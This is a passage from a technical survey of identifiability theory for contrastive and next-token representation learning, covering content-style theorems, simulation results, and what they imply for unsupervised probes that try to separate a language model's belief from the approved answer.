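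The distortion also means the points are no longer evenly spread, which increases the second term of the loss. But at λ = 1 the rate of change of that term is zero, so for small distortions the increase grows with the square of 1 − λ, while the gain from closer partners grows in proportion to 1 − λ. Reducing the distortion from 10% to 1% makes the gain roughly ten times smaller and the increase roughly a hundred times smaller. For λ close enough to 1, the gain is therefore larger. Every rotation has the same loss as the undistorted map, so h_λ has a lower loss than any rotation. This comparison already assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible encoder, so more data or a more flexible encoder would not solve the problem.

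h_λ is invertible, so it loses no information. The theorem shows that a map with the correct geometry can't be optimal, but it doesn't show which map scores best.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues then correct the loss by drawing the random candidates from the same restricted set as the partner, here the same circle of latitude. Rotations now reach the lowest possible loss, but so do many other maps. For example, a map can turn each circle of latitude by a different angle, like the swirl that Ghosh and colleagues applied to a square. Both members of a pair lie on the same circle and turn together, so their dot product doesn't change. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that any invertible rearrangement of the factors also reaches the lowest possible loss if it preserves both the overall distribution and the distribution of partners.

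An encoder can get a perfect score on the corrected loss and still lose information. For example, it could replace u with its absolute value, which folds the southern hemisphere onto the northern one. For two points that share u, the dot product is u² + v · v⁺ before and after the fold, so the score stays perfect even though the encoder no longer distinguishes north from south. If the sign of u stood for whether a model believes a sentence, the belief could disappear from the representation without raising the loss, because training never compares two observations with different values of u.

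Drawing candidates this way also requires knowing u, and in practice the only available substitute is other altered versions of the same observation. Zaliaduonis and colleagues regard the corrected loss mainly as a theoretical diagnostic and argue that something else, such as a suitable network architecture, has to select the right solution.

### The fixed factors as the target

von Kügelgen and colleagues assume exactly the kind of pairs that break Zimmermann's theorem, but they set a different goal. They divide the factors into *content* c, which is the same in both members of a pair, and *style* s, which may change. The observations are x = f(c, s) and x⁺ = f(c, s⁺). The aim is to recover the content and ignore the style.

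Their assumptions about the data are as follows:

- The mixing function is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth too.
- The factors are continuous, with a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere.
- The content is exactly the same in both members of every pair.
- Each style factor has a positive probability of changing, alone or together with others, and when it changes, its new value can fall anywhere in some neighborhood of the old one.

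None of these assumptions requires the factors to be independent. Content factors may depend on each other, style factors may too, and content may cause style. The density condition only excludes exact ties, such as one factor always being twice another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues interpret a positive pair as an observation and its counterfactual, meaning what the observation would have looked like if its style had been different and everything else the same.

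They recover the content as a block. An encoder *block-identifies* the content c if its output is φ(c) for some invertible function φ. This output contains all the information in the content, and the style does not affect it. The style may still be predictable from the output, because the two can be correlated through the content. Similarly, one could usually guess the approved answer from a representation of the belief alone.

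Theorem 4.3 of the paper applies to encoders that are themselves smooth and invertible. If there are n_c content factors, training makes the first n_c outputs agree within each pair by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g(x)_{1:n_c} - g(x^{+})_{1:n_c}\big\rVert^2.$$

Any such encoder that reaches the minimum block-identifies the content through those outputs. Most encoders in use are not invertible, and without that restriction an encoder could minimize this loss by giving every observation the same output. Theorem 4.4 therefore drops invertibility and adds a term for entropy. The encoder now has only n_c outputs, each between 0 and 1, and minimizes

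$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g(x) - g(x^{+})\big\rVert^2 - H(g(x)).$$

The entropy H measures how evenly the outputs fill the unit cube. It is zero if they are uniformly distributed and negative otherwise. Any smooth encoder that minimizes this loss block-identifies the content. As the number of random candidates grows, InfoNCE with squared distance as its measure of dissimilarity approaches the same loss, so the theorem also covers a common training method.

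Both proofs rely on the fact that the lowest possible loss is zero and some encoder reaches it. For Theorem 4.3, that encoder is the true inverse of f. For Theorem 4.4, it extracts the content and uses Darmois's percentile construction to distribute it uniformly over the cube. Every minimizer therefore has zero loss, so its relevant outputs agree within pairs with probability 1.

Suppose that one of these outputs depended on the style, for example by being c + 0.1s. In a pair where s changes from 0.3 to 0.5, the output would change by 0.02, and the loss would be above zero if such pairs had a positive probability. Depending on s only in a small part of the space would not avoid this, because a smooth output that changes with s at one point also changes with s throughout a neighborhood of that point. The last assumption in the list guarantees that some pairs fall in that neighborhood with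 different values of s. The output would differ within those pairs, which contradicts perfect agreement. The outputs can therefore depend only on the content.

The proofs must also show that no content is missing. In Theorem 4.3, the encoder is invertible and has only enough other outputs to hold the style, so the first n_c outputs must hold all the content. The proof of Theorem 4.4 uses a result of Zimmermann and colleagues, which implies that a smooth map from n_c factors to n_c outputs must be invertible if the outputs fill the cube evenly.

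### The block comes whole, and its size must be known

Block-identifiability does not guarantee that the individual factors inside the block can be recovered. As *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) illustrates, if (c₁, c₂) is a valid description of the content, so is (c₁ + c₂, c₁ − c₂), because both stay the same within every pair and each determines the other. Pairs that share content are therefore not enough to identify the separate factors, and the paper proposes designing the alterations so that they identify these factors too.

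This is a serious limitation for recovering a belief. If neither the belief nor the approved answer ever changes within a pair, both belong to the content, along with the sentence's topic and anything else that stays fixed. A perfectly trained encoder recovers all of this content as one block, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the coordinate for the belief over the one for the approved answer or any blend of the two.

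Restricting the encoder to a single output doesn't help. The theorems assume that n_c is known, and a wrong value changes what the encoder learns. If there are two content factors but only one output, the percentiles of c₁, c₂ and c₁ + c₂ all get a perfect score, because each agrees within pairs and is evenly spread from 0 to 1. The training objective therefore doesn't determine which one the encoder learns.

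Too many outputs cause the opposite problem. Suppose there is one content factor, c, and the encoder has two outputs. If both depend only on c, the representations lie along a curve in the unit square. A curve has no area, so the entropy is minus infinity, the worst possible value. The encoder can score better by using the spare output for style, even though its outputs then differ somewhat between the two views in a pair.

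The same calculation shows why the theorem needs continuous factors. An encoder that outputs only a yes/no factor produces just two different values, and its entropy is again minus infinity. With the exact loss of Theorem 4.4, an encoder that reads only a yes/no belief would therefore get the worst possible score. A belief that can be any probability between 0 and 1 would fit the theorem better. Von Kügelgen and colleagues expect that future work can relax the assumption of continuous factors, which is common in this literature.

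### Why the same pairs can fail one theorem and satisfy the other

The two families start from different pairs and recover different things:

| | Zimmermann and colleagues | von Kügelgen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the factors | Even over a sphere or a convex region | Any smooth density that is positive almost everywhere |
| Change within pairs | Every factor can change, in a known form | Content never changes; each style factor sometimes does |
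| What training recovers | All factors, up to a rotation, reflection or affine map | The content block, up to any invertible map |
| What must be known | The form of the partner distribution | The number of content factors |

Zimmermann's theorem recovers geometry because how often a partner appears at a given place depends on how far away that place is, and the encoder reproduces those distances. If u never changes within pairs, the pairs contain no information about the distance between two values of u. For example, we can't learn whether 0.2 is closer to 0.3 than to 0.9 if no pair joins two different values. On the globe, the random candidates do include other latitudes, but they only push the representations apart.

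The theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues separate u from the rest without those distances, using the fact that u stays fixed while everything else moves. But without the distances, φ may stretch or bend the content in any invertible way, so the belief may no longer lie along a straight direction, and the order of its values may be reversed.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues call these two accounts of contrastive learning the *recovery explanation* and the *invariance explanation*. They prefer recovery, partly because invariance leaves open which factors count as nuisances, and a later task may need a factor that training has discarded. Someone looking only for a belief wouldn't mind losing the other factors, but would still have to worry about which factors are discarded, because that depends on how the pairs are made. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) note in *Identifiability Results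 for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that a style factor with zero probability of changing would be a content factor.

In principle, a very rare change is enough to remove a factor from the content. Suppose the approved answer changes in one pair in a thousand while the belief stays the same. The approved answer is then style, and the best encoder, given exact knowledge of the distribution, ignores it. But if including it shifts an output by 0.5 in those rare pairs, the average penalty is only 0.001 × 0.5² = 0.00025. With finite data and imperfect training, such a small difference would be easy to miss.

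By the same rule, if a model's belief shifts slightly between the members of some pairs, it no longer counts as content, and the best encoder discards it. Daunhawer and colleagues note that a supposedly shared factor can differ within a pair for ordinary reasons, such as occlusion or measurement error. They add that these differences make content harder to distinguish from style, and they leave partly shared factors to future work.

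*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) distinguishes between pairs that researchers construct and pairs that they find. Researchers can construct pairs so that a chosen factor stays the same, but for found pairs they have to argue that it does. Even constructed pairs need some argument when the factor is internal to a model, because researchers control the text but not what the model computes from it.

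### What the pairing itself contributes

The theorems depend on knowing which observations belong together. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) reviews the case where this is unknown and there are only two separate collections with the same kind of content, such as photographs and unpaired sketches. One can still train encoders so that the two sets of representations have the same distribution, but this isn't enough to identify the content. Researchers have had to add assumptions, for example that content and style are independent, or that each factor affects only a few of the observed coordinates.

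Knowing the pairs is not enough either if there are only finitely many of them and the encoder is very flexible. Karakasis and Saad explain this for methods that look for strongly correlated outputs. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and the encoder gives each observation one output, with the usual requirement that outputs have mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder could give both members of one pair the value 22.4, both members of another the value −22.4, and everything else 0. These outputs meet the requirement and agree perfectly in all 1,000 pairs, but the encoder has only memorized two pairs and learned nothing about what partners share. The identifiability theorems avoid this case by requiring agreement over the whole distribution, so one should check agreement on pairs not used in training.

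### Different modalities

A single mixing function for both members of a pair is reasonable for two versions of an image, but not for an image and its caption. Daunhawer and colleagues allow two mixing functions, and also factors that affect only one modality:

$$x_1 = f_1(c, s, m_1), \qquad x_2 = f_2(c, s^{+}, m_2).$$

In the example of images with captions, an object's shape and position are content. Its color is style because the caption uses an approximate color name from a palette that varies. Lighting is specific to the image and phrasing to the caption.

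Each modality has its own encoder with n_c outputs between 0 and 1, and training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g_1(x_1) - g_2(x_2)\big\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(g_1(x_1)) + H(g_2(x_2))\big].$$

Daunhawer and colleagues prove that each encoder then block-identifies the content. As before, if the image encoder's output depended on the lighting, it could not always match the output of the caption encoder, which has no access to the lighting. Content and style may still depend on each other, but the factors specific to each modality must be independent of everything else. The theorem still requires a known content size, continuous factors and exact agreement in content.

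With separate mixing functions, a pair could consist of activations from two layers of a language model, or from two different models. The independence requirement is harder to meet for these pairs, because whatever else a layer represents probably depends on the shared content.

### More than two views

*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) allows any number of *views*, which are observations of the same underlying case, such as a patient's X-ray, MRI scan and blood test. Each view may depend on only some of the factors. The paper defines the content of a set of views as the factors that affect all of them. If each view has its own encoder, and the encoders minimize the total disagreement between every two outputs minus the sum of the outputs' entropies, then each encoder block-identifies that content. The assumptions about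 smoothness, density and known content size still apply, and the factors may depend on one another.

Content is therefore relative to the views one compares. In their running example there are six factors and four views, and each view lacks one factor. View 1 lacks z₆, view 2 lacks z₄, view 3 lacks z₅ and view 4 lacks z₃. Comparing different views gives these blocks:

| Views compared | Factors that all of them share |
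|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₅ |
| 1 and 3 | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | z₁, z₂, z₃ |
| All four | z₁, z₂ |

Each added view can only narrow the shared block or leave it unchanged. Adding views that lack the other factors in the block can therefore isolate one factor, but an added view can also remove the factor we want. *DISCERN* (2026), a paper on combining medical data, gives a case in which two of three views share a factor that the third lacks. That factor can't be recovered from what all three share, however informative it is. In the same way, adding a view that doesn't depend on a model's belief would remove the belief from the shared block.

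Yao and colleagues also give rules for combining identified blocks. The overlap of two blocks is always identifiable, so the first two rows of the table are enough to recover the block of z₁, z₂ and z₃ without comparing views 2 and 3. The part of one block that lies outside the other is identifiable if it is independent of the overlap. In the example, z₅ can be isolated if it is independent of z₁, z₂ and z₃. The union of two blocks is identifiable if the overlap and the two remaining parts are all independent of one another.

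Another theorem doesn't require knowing the size of each shared block. Each view gets a single encoder, and learned switches select which of its outputs to compare with those of other views. Among the solutions with the lowest loss, the method chooses one that shares as many outputs as possible. It still requires knowing the total number of factors behind each view, and Yao and colleagues warn that the best switch settings are difficult to find with finite data.

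None of these rules separates z₁ from z₂. Both factors affect all four views, so every shared block and every overlap contains both, and every remainder contains neither. If a belief and an approved answer both affected every view, the rules could not separate them either, and adding more views of the same kind would not help. Separating them requires at least one view that the approved answer does not affect, or pairs in which the approved answer changes while the belief stays the same.

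## Simulations in which the true factors are known

Researchers can test these theorems directly on data they generate. They draw latent factors from a chosen distribution, pass them through a mixing function, and train an encoder on the resulting observations alone. They then compare the encoder's output with the factors they drew.

The usual measure is R², the share of a factor's variation that a regression can predict from the representation. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the factor's average. The regression can be linear or nonlinear, and a factor that the encoder has distorted nonlinearly can have a high nonlinear score and a low linear one. To check individual factors, researchers also use the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which matches each factor with its own output and averages the absolute correlations.

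### Content and style in synthetic data

Von Kügelgen and colleagues drew five content factors and five style factors from normal distributions and mixed them with an invertible neural network. To make the second member of each pair, they added random noise to each style factor with a fixed probability. They then trained an encoder with five outputs using the InfoNCE loss and scored it with nonlinear regression.

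When all the factors were independent, R² was 1.00 for content and at most 0.07 for style. With correlations among the content factors and among the style factors, R² was 0.98 for content and 0.37 for style. When style also depended on content, the scores were 0.99 and 0.80. The theorem allows the encoder's output to be any invertible function of the content, but in these simulations the function was nearly linear. Even in the last case, a linear regression recovered the content with an R² of 0.98.

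A style score of 0.80 is compatible with the theorem, because content alone can predict style that depends on it. Suppose the style is s = 2c + e, where the content c and the noise e are independent and each has variance 1. Then s has variance 5, of which c contributes 4, so a regression on c alone reaches an R² of 0.80.

This can't explain the score of 0.37, because content and style were independent in that case. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute the score to spare capacity. Correlated factors vary mainly in a few directions, so three outputs were almost enough to hold all five content factors, and the encoder used the rest for style. Under the theorem, five correlated factors still count as five, so here the trained networks did fall short of the ideal optimum.

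Daunhawer and colleagues told the two explanations apart by repeating the simulation with two different mixing functions and, after training, shuffling the content among the test cases. Each new observation then combined the content of one case with the style of another. If a regression could still predict the style, that information had to come from the style itself rather than from the content.

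| Dependence in the training data | R² for style, ordinary test | R² for style, shuffled test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Within content and within style | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Style depends on content | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The encoders trained for longer before the shuffled test, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. But the drop from 0.87 to 0.03 is too large to leave much doubt.

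The simulations also confirm that the number of outputs matters. With a single output and five independent content factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues obtained an R² of about 0.2 for content, roughly what recovering one of the five factors would give. Daunhawer and colleagues tried to estimate the right number by plotting the loss on held-out pairs against the number of outputs. The curve bent clearly at five, the correct number. On a harder dataset with three content factors, the bend was somewhere between two and four.

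### How the choice of alteration decides what the encoder learns

In these simulations, the researchers changed the style factors directly. In practice, people alter finished images, and it is less clear which factors this changes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore built *Causal3DIdent*, a set of computer-rendered images showing seven classes of object, such as teapots, hares and cows. Ten other factors set the object's position and rotation, the position of a spotlight, and the colors of the object, the spotlight and the background. Some of these factors depend on the object's class. Hares, for example, tend to match the color of their surroundings.

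They trained an image network with eight outputs on two kinds of pairs. For some pairs they altered the finished images, and for others they changed chosen factors and used images rendered from the new values. The table gives some of the results. The class scores are the share of objects that a linear classifier named correctly (guessing would give 0.14), and the other scores are R².

| How they made the pairs | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Background color |
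|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and color distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and color distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| New positions, rendered | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| New positions and colors, rendered | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

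Class is content in every row, so a perfect encoder would always recover it. With small crops alone, however, the classifier predicted class no better than chance, while background color was perfectly readable. Like class, background color stays the same under cropping, and it is apparently much easier to learn. Adding color distortion turned background color into style, and the class score rose from 0.14 to 1.00.

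The alteration therefore determines what counts as content, but training may recover only the easiest part of it. If the members of a pair share a belief and also a topic or a turn of phrase, an encoder could score well using the topic or the phrase alone.

In von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiments, the position of the spotlight was readable at 0.93 after small crops and color distortion, even though it is independent of the class. This casts doubt on their conclusion that cropping and color distortion together isolate class as the only content.

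When they changed the factors directly, the class score was 1.00 in every case. They suggest two reasons why altering the images gave worse results. Distorting the colors produces combinations that the renderer never would, which adds new factors, and any of these that stays constant can take the place of class. Altering an image also tends to change several factors together, while the theorem requires enough variety in how the style factors change.

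### Wrong assumptions about the factors

Zimmermann and colleagues simulated ten factors and violated their theorem's assumptions about the spread of the factors, the distribution of partners, or both. Linear R² stayed between 98% and 99.9%, close to the 99.7% reached by a network trained with the true factors as labels.

Recovery of the individual factors was less robust. For factors in a box-shaped region, the MCC was above 98% if the encoder's outputs were also confined to a box. With unbounded outputs, it fell to between 44% and 60% whenever the true or the assumed partner distribution was normal, because a rotation of the factors cannot then be detected.

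Linear recovery also failed under one violation, in which Zimmermann and colleagues concentrated all the factors in a region smaller than the typical distance between partners. R² dropped sharply because InfoNCE can learn from pairs only if partners are more alike than random observations are.

They also created *3DIdent*, the predecessor of Causal3DIdent, with 250,000 rendered images of a single kind of object and ten independent factors:

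| How they made the pairs | Space of the encoder's outputs | Linear R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal changes to the factors | Box | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Normal changes to the factors | Unbounded | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Normal changes to the factors | Sphere | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Altered images | Sphere | 45.5% | 46.3% |

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that training recovers the factors even under severe violations of the assumptions. The first two rows support this for recovery up to a linear map, but the last two don't. The last row is also the closest to common practice.

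### Factors that change by unequal amounts

Alterations rarely change all factors equally. A tight crop may change an object's position a great deal and its color hardly at all. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, studied this case between the two families of theorems, in which every factor changes within pairs but some change more than others. They give each factor a weight λ_i, where a larger weight means a smaller change:

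$$p(z^{+} \mid z) \propto \exp\Big\{-\sum_i \lambda_i\,(z_i^{+} - z_i)^2\Big\}.$$

Ordinary InfoNCE treats all directions alike, so it can't represent such a distribution. Their modified loss, *AnInfoNCE* (for "anisotropic", or differing by direction), measures similarity with a learned weight for each output:

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(g(x), g(x^{+})\big) = -\sum_i \hat\lambda_i\,\big(g_i(x) - g_i(x^{+})\big)^2.$$

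Rusak and colleagues prove that an encoder with the lowest possible loss recovers all the factors and can blend only those with equal weights. If a model's belief changed by a different amount from everything else, such an encoder would therefore represent it in a separate output, but that output would be unlabeled.

In the first simulation, five factors had a weight of 5 and the other five had a larger weight, such as 25. With weights of 5 and 25, the first group changes about 2.2 times as much as the second. Ordinary InfoNCE failed to recover the first group, with an R² near 0, while AnInfoNCE recovered both groups and learned nearly the correct weights.

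Their next mixing function was a network that generates images of handwritten digits, and they gave each of its ten factors a different weight. With weights from 5 to 50, linear R² was 99.7% for AnInfoNCE and 77.4% for ordinary InfoNCE. With weights from 5 to 200, the scores were 99.6% and 76.3%.

The advantage shrank when Rusak and colleagues made pairs by altering finished images instead. In one experiment on handwritten digits, they changed only how they made the pairs, and linear R² for AnInfoNCE fell from 1.00 to 0.44, compared with 0.34 for ordinary InfoNCE. They found that the changes in the factors didn't follow the assumed bell-shaped distribution when an image was altered. Sometimes the distribution of a factor's changes had two peaks.

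On Causal3DIdent, too, AnInfoNCE worked best on pairs made by changing factors. Its nonlinear R² was 0.94, against 0.24 for ordinary InfoNCE, and both losses gave perfect classification. On pairs made by altering images, AnInfoNCE still recovered more of the factors (0.65 against 0.51), but its classification accuracy was 84%, against 100% for ordinary InfoNCE.

The same trade-off appeared on photographs. Nobody knows the true factors of a photograph, so Rusak and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could tell from the representation how they had altered the image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, AnInfoNCE raised the classifier's accuracy from 57.7% to 80.5% (chance is 50%), but accuracy at naming the object fell from 90.9% to 88.4%. On the larger ImageNet collection, object accuracy fell from 68.2% to 59.0%. High accuracy on one task is therefore poor evidence that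 an encoder has recovered the factors behind the data, and the same is true of a truth probe's accuracy.

### When one factor never changes, and what architecture can repair

Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which one factor stays fixed within every pair. Their latent factors were the three coordinates of a point on a sphere. They used five mixing functions, including one that left the point unchanged, a spiral twist, and a random invertible network.

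When every coordinate could change within pairs, a general-purpose encoder reached a linear R² of at least 0.99 on all five. Fixing one coordinate reduced the score to between 0.05 and 0.25 on four of them. On the fifth, the spiral, it averaged 0.72 but varied widely between runs. Even when the observations were the factors themselves, and the encoder only had to copy its input, R² was 0.06. In a separate test with ten factors, fixing one reduced R² from at least 0.97 to about 0.02.

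These scores show that the encoder lost the geometry, but it may still have kept the fixed coordinate. That coordinate accounts for a third of the total variation on the sphere, so an encoder that recovered only that coordinate, and represented it linearly, would get an R² of about 0.33. An encoder could instead map the coordinate onto a long curve that winds around the sphere. This would keep all the information about the coordinate, as the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues allows, but a linear regression couldn't recover it. Zaliaduonis and colleagues used only linear and geometric measures, so their results don't show whether this happened.

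Next they replaced the general-purpose encoder with specialized ones, each designed to reverse a particular mixing function. This raised R² to between 0.88 and 1.00 on the four mixing functions for which they could build such an encoder. The better encoders also had a higher loss. When the observations were the factors themselves, the loss was 6.06 for the specialized encoder and 5.71 for the distorted solution. Choosing the run with the lowest loss would therefore have selected the wrong representation, as their theorem predicts.

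Correcting the loss helped less. With the random candidates drawn from points with the same fixed coordinate, the general-purpose encoder scored between 0.60 and 0.65. The full correction lowered the specialized encoders' scores to between 0.57 and 0.71, which is consistent with the proof that many distorted maps also reach the lowest corrected loss.

Architecture can thus make up for missing variation in the pairs, but much of the answer was built into the specialized encoders. The spiral encoder untwisted points at a rate the researchers had supplied. Restricting a truth probe to be linear is a similar assumption. It helps if the model represents its belief linearly, but the probe's loss alone can't confirm that it does.

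A weaker form of built-in knowledge also seemed to help on CIFAR-10. Zaliaduonis and colleagues compared three networks of about 11 million parameters each. A convolutional network, which assumes that neighboring pixels are related, gave better classification than a vision transformer, which assumes less of this structure. Both did better than a plain network that treats the image as a list of numbers. The convolutional network's lead over the plain network grew when the researchers left out cropping. They present this only as a check on the theory's general direction, since the true factors of these photographs are unknown.

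### From images to text

The simulation closest to language uses Daunhawer and colleagues' rendered images and captions, which share an object's shape and position. Each caption uses one of five phrasings, chosen at random. The encoders recovered the shared content well once they had three or four outputs. A perfect encoder would also have discarded the phrasing, but a classifier could identify it from the text representation with 48% to 80% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

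The likely cause is that shape and position took only a few discrete values in this dataset, while the theorem assumes continuous factors. In further simulations, Daunhawer and colleagues made one group of factors discrete at a time. When only style was discrete, it did no harm. When content was discrete, the encoder still recovered it but also picked up a good deal of style, especially when the content had few possible values. They tested between three and ten values. A yes-or-no belief has only two, so an encoder trained to find it would probably pick up other features as well.

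The theorems describe trained networks well when researchers build the data to fit the assumptions and change the factors directly. Research on language models is closer to the experiments with altered images, because researchers can change the text but can't change the belief alone. They also have no list of true factors to check the result against. Establishing whether a language model's activations satisfy the assumptions therefore requires evidence from the models themselves, not from simulations.

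## Proofs about language models' own representations

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the text before it. The last step of this prediction has nearly the same form as InfoNCE. The network turns the text x into a *context vector* f(x), the activation at its last layer. It also stores a *token vector* g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, and it scores each token by the dot product of the two vectors:

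$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\{f(x)\cdot g(y)\}}{\sum_{y'} \exp\{f(x)\cdot g(y')\}}.$$

Since this formula describes the model itself, theorists can prove things about f(x) without assuming anything about how people produce text.

### The same probabilities, the same vectors up to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied how far the probabilities determine the vectors. They don't determine them completely, because different vectors can give the same scores. For example, a context vector (1, 2) and a token vector (3, 1) give a score of 5, and so do (2, 2) and (1.5, 1). Doubling the first coordinate of every context vector and halving it in every token vector changes no probability. More generally, the context vectors can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the token vectors are changed to cancel its effect. InfoNCE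 with cosine similarity allowed only rotations because a single encoder produced both vectors.

Roeder and colleagues proved that the context vectors have no other ambiguity if the token vectors are varied enough. Suppose a second model, with vectors f̃ and g̃, assigns the same probabilities. Dividing the probability of a token y_i by that of a reference token y_0 cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

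$$\big(g(y_i)-g(y_0)\big)\cdot f(x) = \big(\tilde g(y_i)-\tilde g(y_0)\big)\cdot \tilde f(x).$$

In two dimensions, three tokens are enough to finish the proof. Suppose that in the first model the reference token has the vector (0, 0), the other two have (3, 1) and (1, 1), and their log-odds against the reference are 5 and 3. The context vector (a, b) then satisfies 3a + b = 5 and a + b = 3, so it is (1, 2). In the second model, the token vectors are (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 1), and the same log-odds give (2, 2). If the last token vector in the first model were (6, 2) instead of (1, 1), the second equation would be 6a + 2b = 10, which is twice the first, and many context vectors would fit.

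With d coordinates, the proof needs d + 1 tokens. Stack the d differences between token vectors as the rows of matrices G and G̃. Then G f(x) = G̃ f̃(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

$$f(x) = G^{-1}\tilde G\,\tilde f(x) = M\tilde f(x).$$

The matrix M is the same for every text, because G and G̃ contain only token vectors. A model whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates needs 4,097 suitable tokens, and vocabularies usually have tens of thousands. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild, since vectors that start from random values are almost never linearly dependent. They list GPT-2 and GPT-3 among the models that fit the formula. They also trained two small word-prediction models on the same text, and a linear map brought the vectors of one close to those of the other.

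The theorem doesn't require independent factors or positive pairs, but it only compares one model with another and doesn't relate their representations to the causes of the text. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, call this kind of result *statistical* identifiability, meaning that training gives the same representation every time, up to a simple map. They use *structural* identifiability for cases where the representation matches hidden causes of the data, as in the theorems about content and style.

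### All or none

The same algebra converts a probe for one model into a probe for the other. If f(x) = M f̃(x), then w · f(x) = (Mᵀw) · f̃(x). In the example, a probe with weights (4, 1) gives the context vector (1, 2) a score of 6. In the second model, the converted weights (2, 1) give (2, 2) the same score.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extended this to models with different numbers of coordinates and to token vectors that are not varied enough for the earlier result. Its theorem covers only the part of the context vector that affects the probabilities. Within that part, a linear property holds in all models with the same probabilities or in none of them. If all the differences between token vectors lie in a plane, for example, the component of the context vector perpendicular to that plane can take any value without changing a prediction, so a property stored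 there may be linear in one model and nonlinear in another. The theorem's all-or-none guarantee would therefore not apply to a belief that the last layer encodes but the next-token probabilities don't reflect.

Marconato and colleagues define linear probing by the model's own replies. Take a text s and append a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?". The model can be linearly probed for q if some weights W and b satisfy

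$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W f(s) + b\big)_i = p(y_i \mid s, q)$$

for every text s, where the probabilities on the right cover only the permitted replies, here "yes" and "no". The probe therefore predicts, from the text alone, what the model would reply if someone asked. With the question "Is this statement true?", it predicts the reply to that question. The reply may express the belief or the approved answer, and the definition makes no distinction between them.

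The theorem applies to every linear property, so it can't identify which direction represents truth. If the belief and the approved answer are both linearly readable in one model, both are linearly readable in every equivalent model. Training a probe without labels has the same problem. The loss usually depends only on the probe's outputs, so each perfect solution in one model has a counterpart in an equivalent model with exactly the same outputs, whether the probe reads the belief or something else.

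The angle between two probes can differ between equivalent models. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in the first model, but their counterparts (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) in the second are not. Finding that several truth directions are perpendicular in one model therefore doesn't guarantee that they are perpendicular in an equivalent model with the same next-token probabilities. The directions of greatest variance can also differ, since stretching a coordinate increases its variance. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers nevertheless keep finding parallel directions with methods based on variance. They suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm makes some of the equivalent models more likely than others.

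"All or none" also leaves open whether a given property is linear. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) gives a theory in which directions become linearly readable when they are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In general, though, the theory identifies only a subspace, not any individual feature within it.

### From vectors to the causes of the text

Connecting the vectors to hidden causes requires a model of how text arises. In *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025), discrete concepts c generate both the text so far and the next token:

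$$p(x,y) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(x \mid c)\,p(y \mid c).$$

The concepts may depend on one another in any way, and the text need not reveal them completely. The paper assumes perfect next-token prediction and a large enough set of tokens that differ both in their vectors and in what they indicate about the concepts. It concludes that

$$f(x) \approx A \log p(c \mid x) + k,$$

where A is an invertible matrix, k is a constant vector, and log p(c | x) lists the log-probability of each possible value of c given the text. If there were a single yes/no concept, its log-odds would then be a linear function of the context vector, which would explain why linear probes work.

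How good the approximation is depends on one step of the proof, which replaces the logarithm of a sum with a weighted sum of logarithms:

$$\log \sum_c p(y \mid c)\,p(c \mid x) \approx \sum_c p(c \mid y)\log p(c \mid x) + b_y.$$

Liu and colleagues argue that the approximation becomes tight as the text settles the value of c. But their argument also treats the next token as settling it, and a single token often doesn't. Suppose that half of all writers accept a claim and half reject it. The next token is "yes" or "no". Those who accept the claim write "yes" 80% of the time, and those who reject it do so 20% of the time. The table compares the true log-odds of "yes" with the approximation:

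| Probability, given the text, that the writer accepts the claim | True log-odds of "yes" | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| 0.99 | 1.35 | 2.76 |
| 0.999 | 1.38 | 4.14 |

The approximation gets worse as the text becomes more informative. It would be exact if people who accept the claim always wrote "yes" and everyone else always wrote "no". Even when the approximation is poor, the true log-odds rise with the probability, so a linear probe could still rank texts correctly, but it couldn't recover the probability itself.

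The quantity p(c | x) is what an ideal reader would infer about the causes of the text. In the example, the cause is the writer's opinion, and another may be what the audience wants to hear. A model that predicts text well would have to track both, but neither has to be what the model itself takes to be true.

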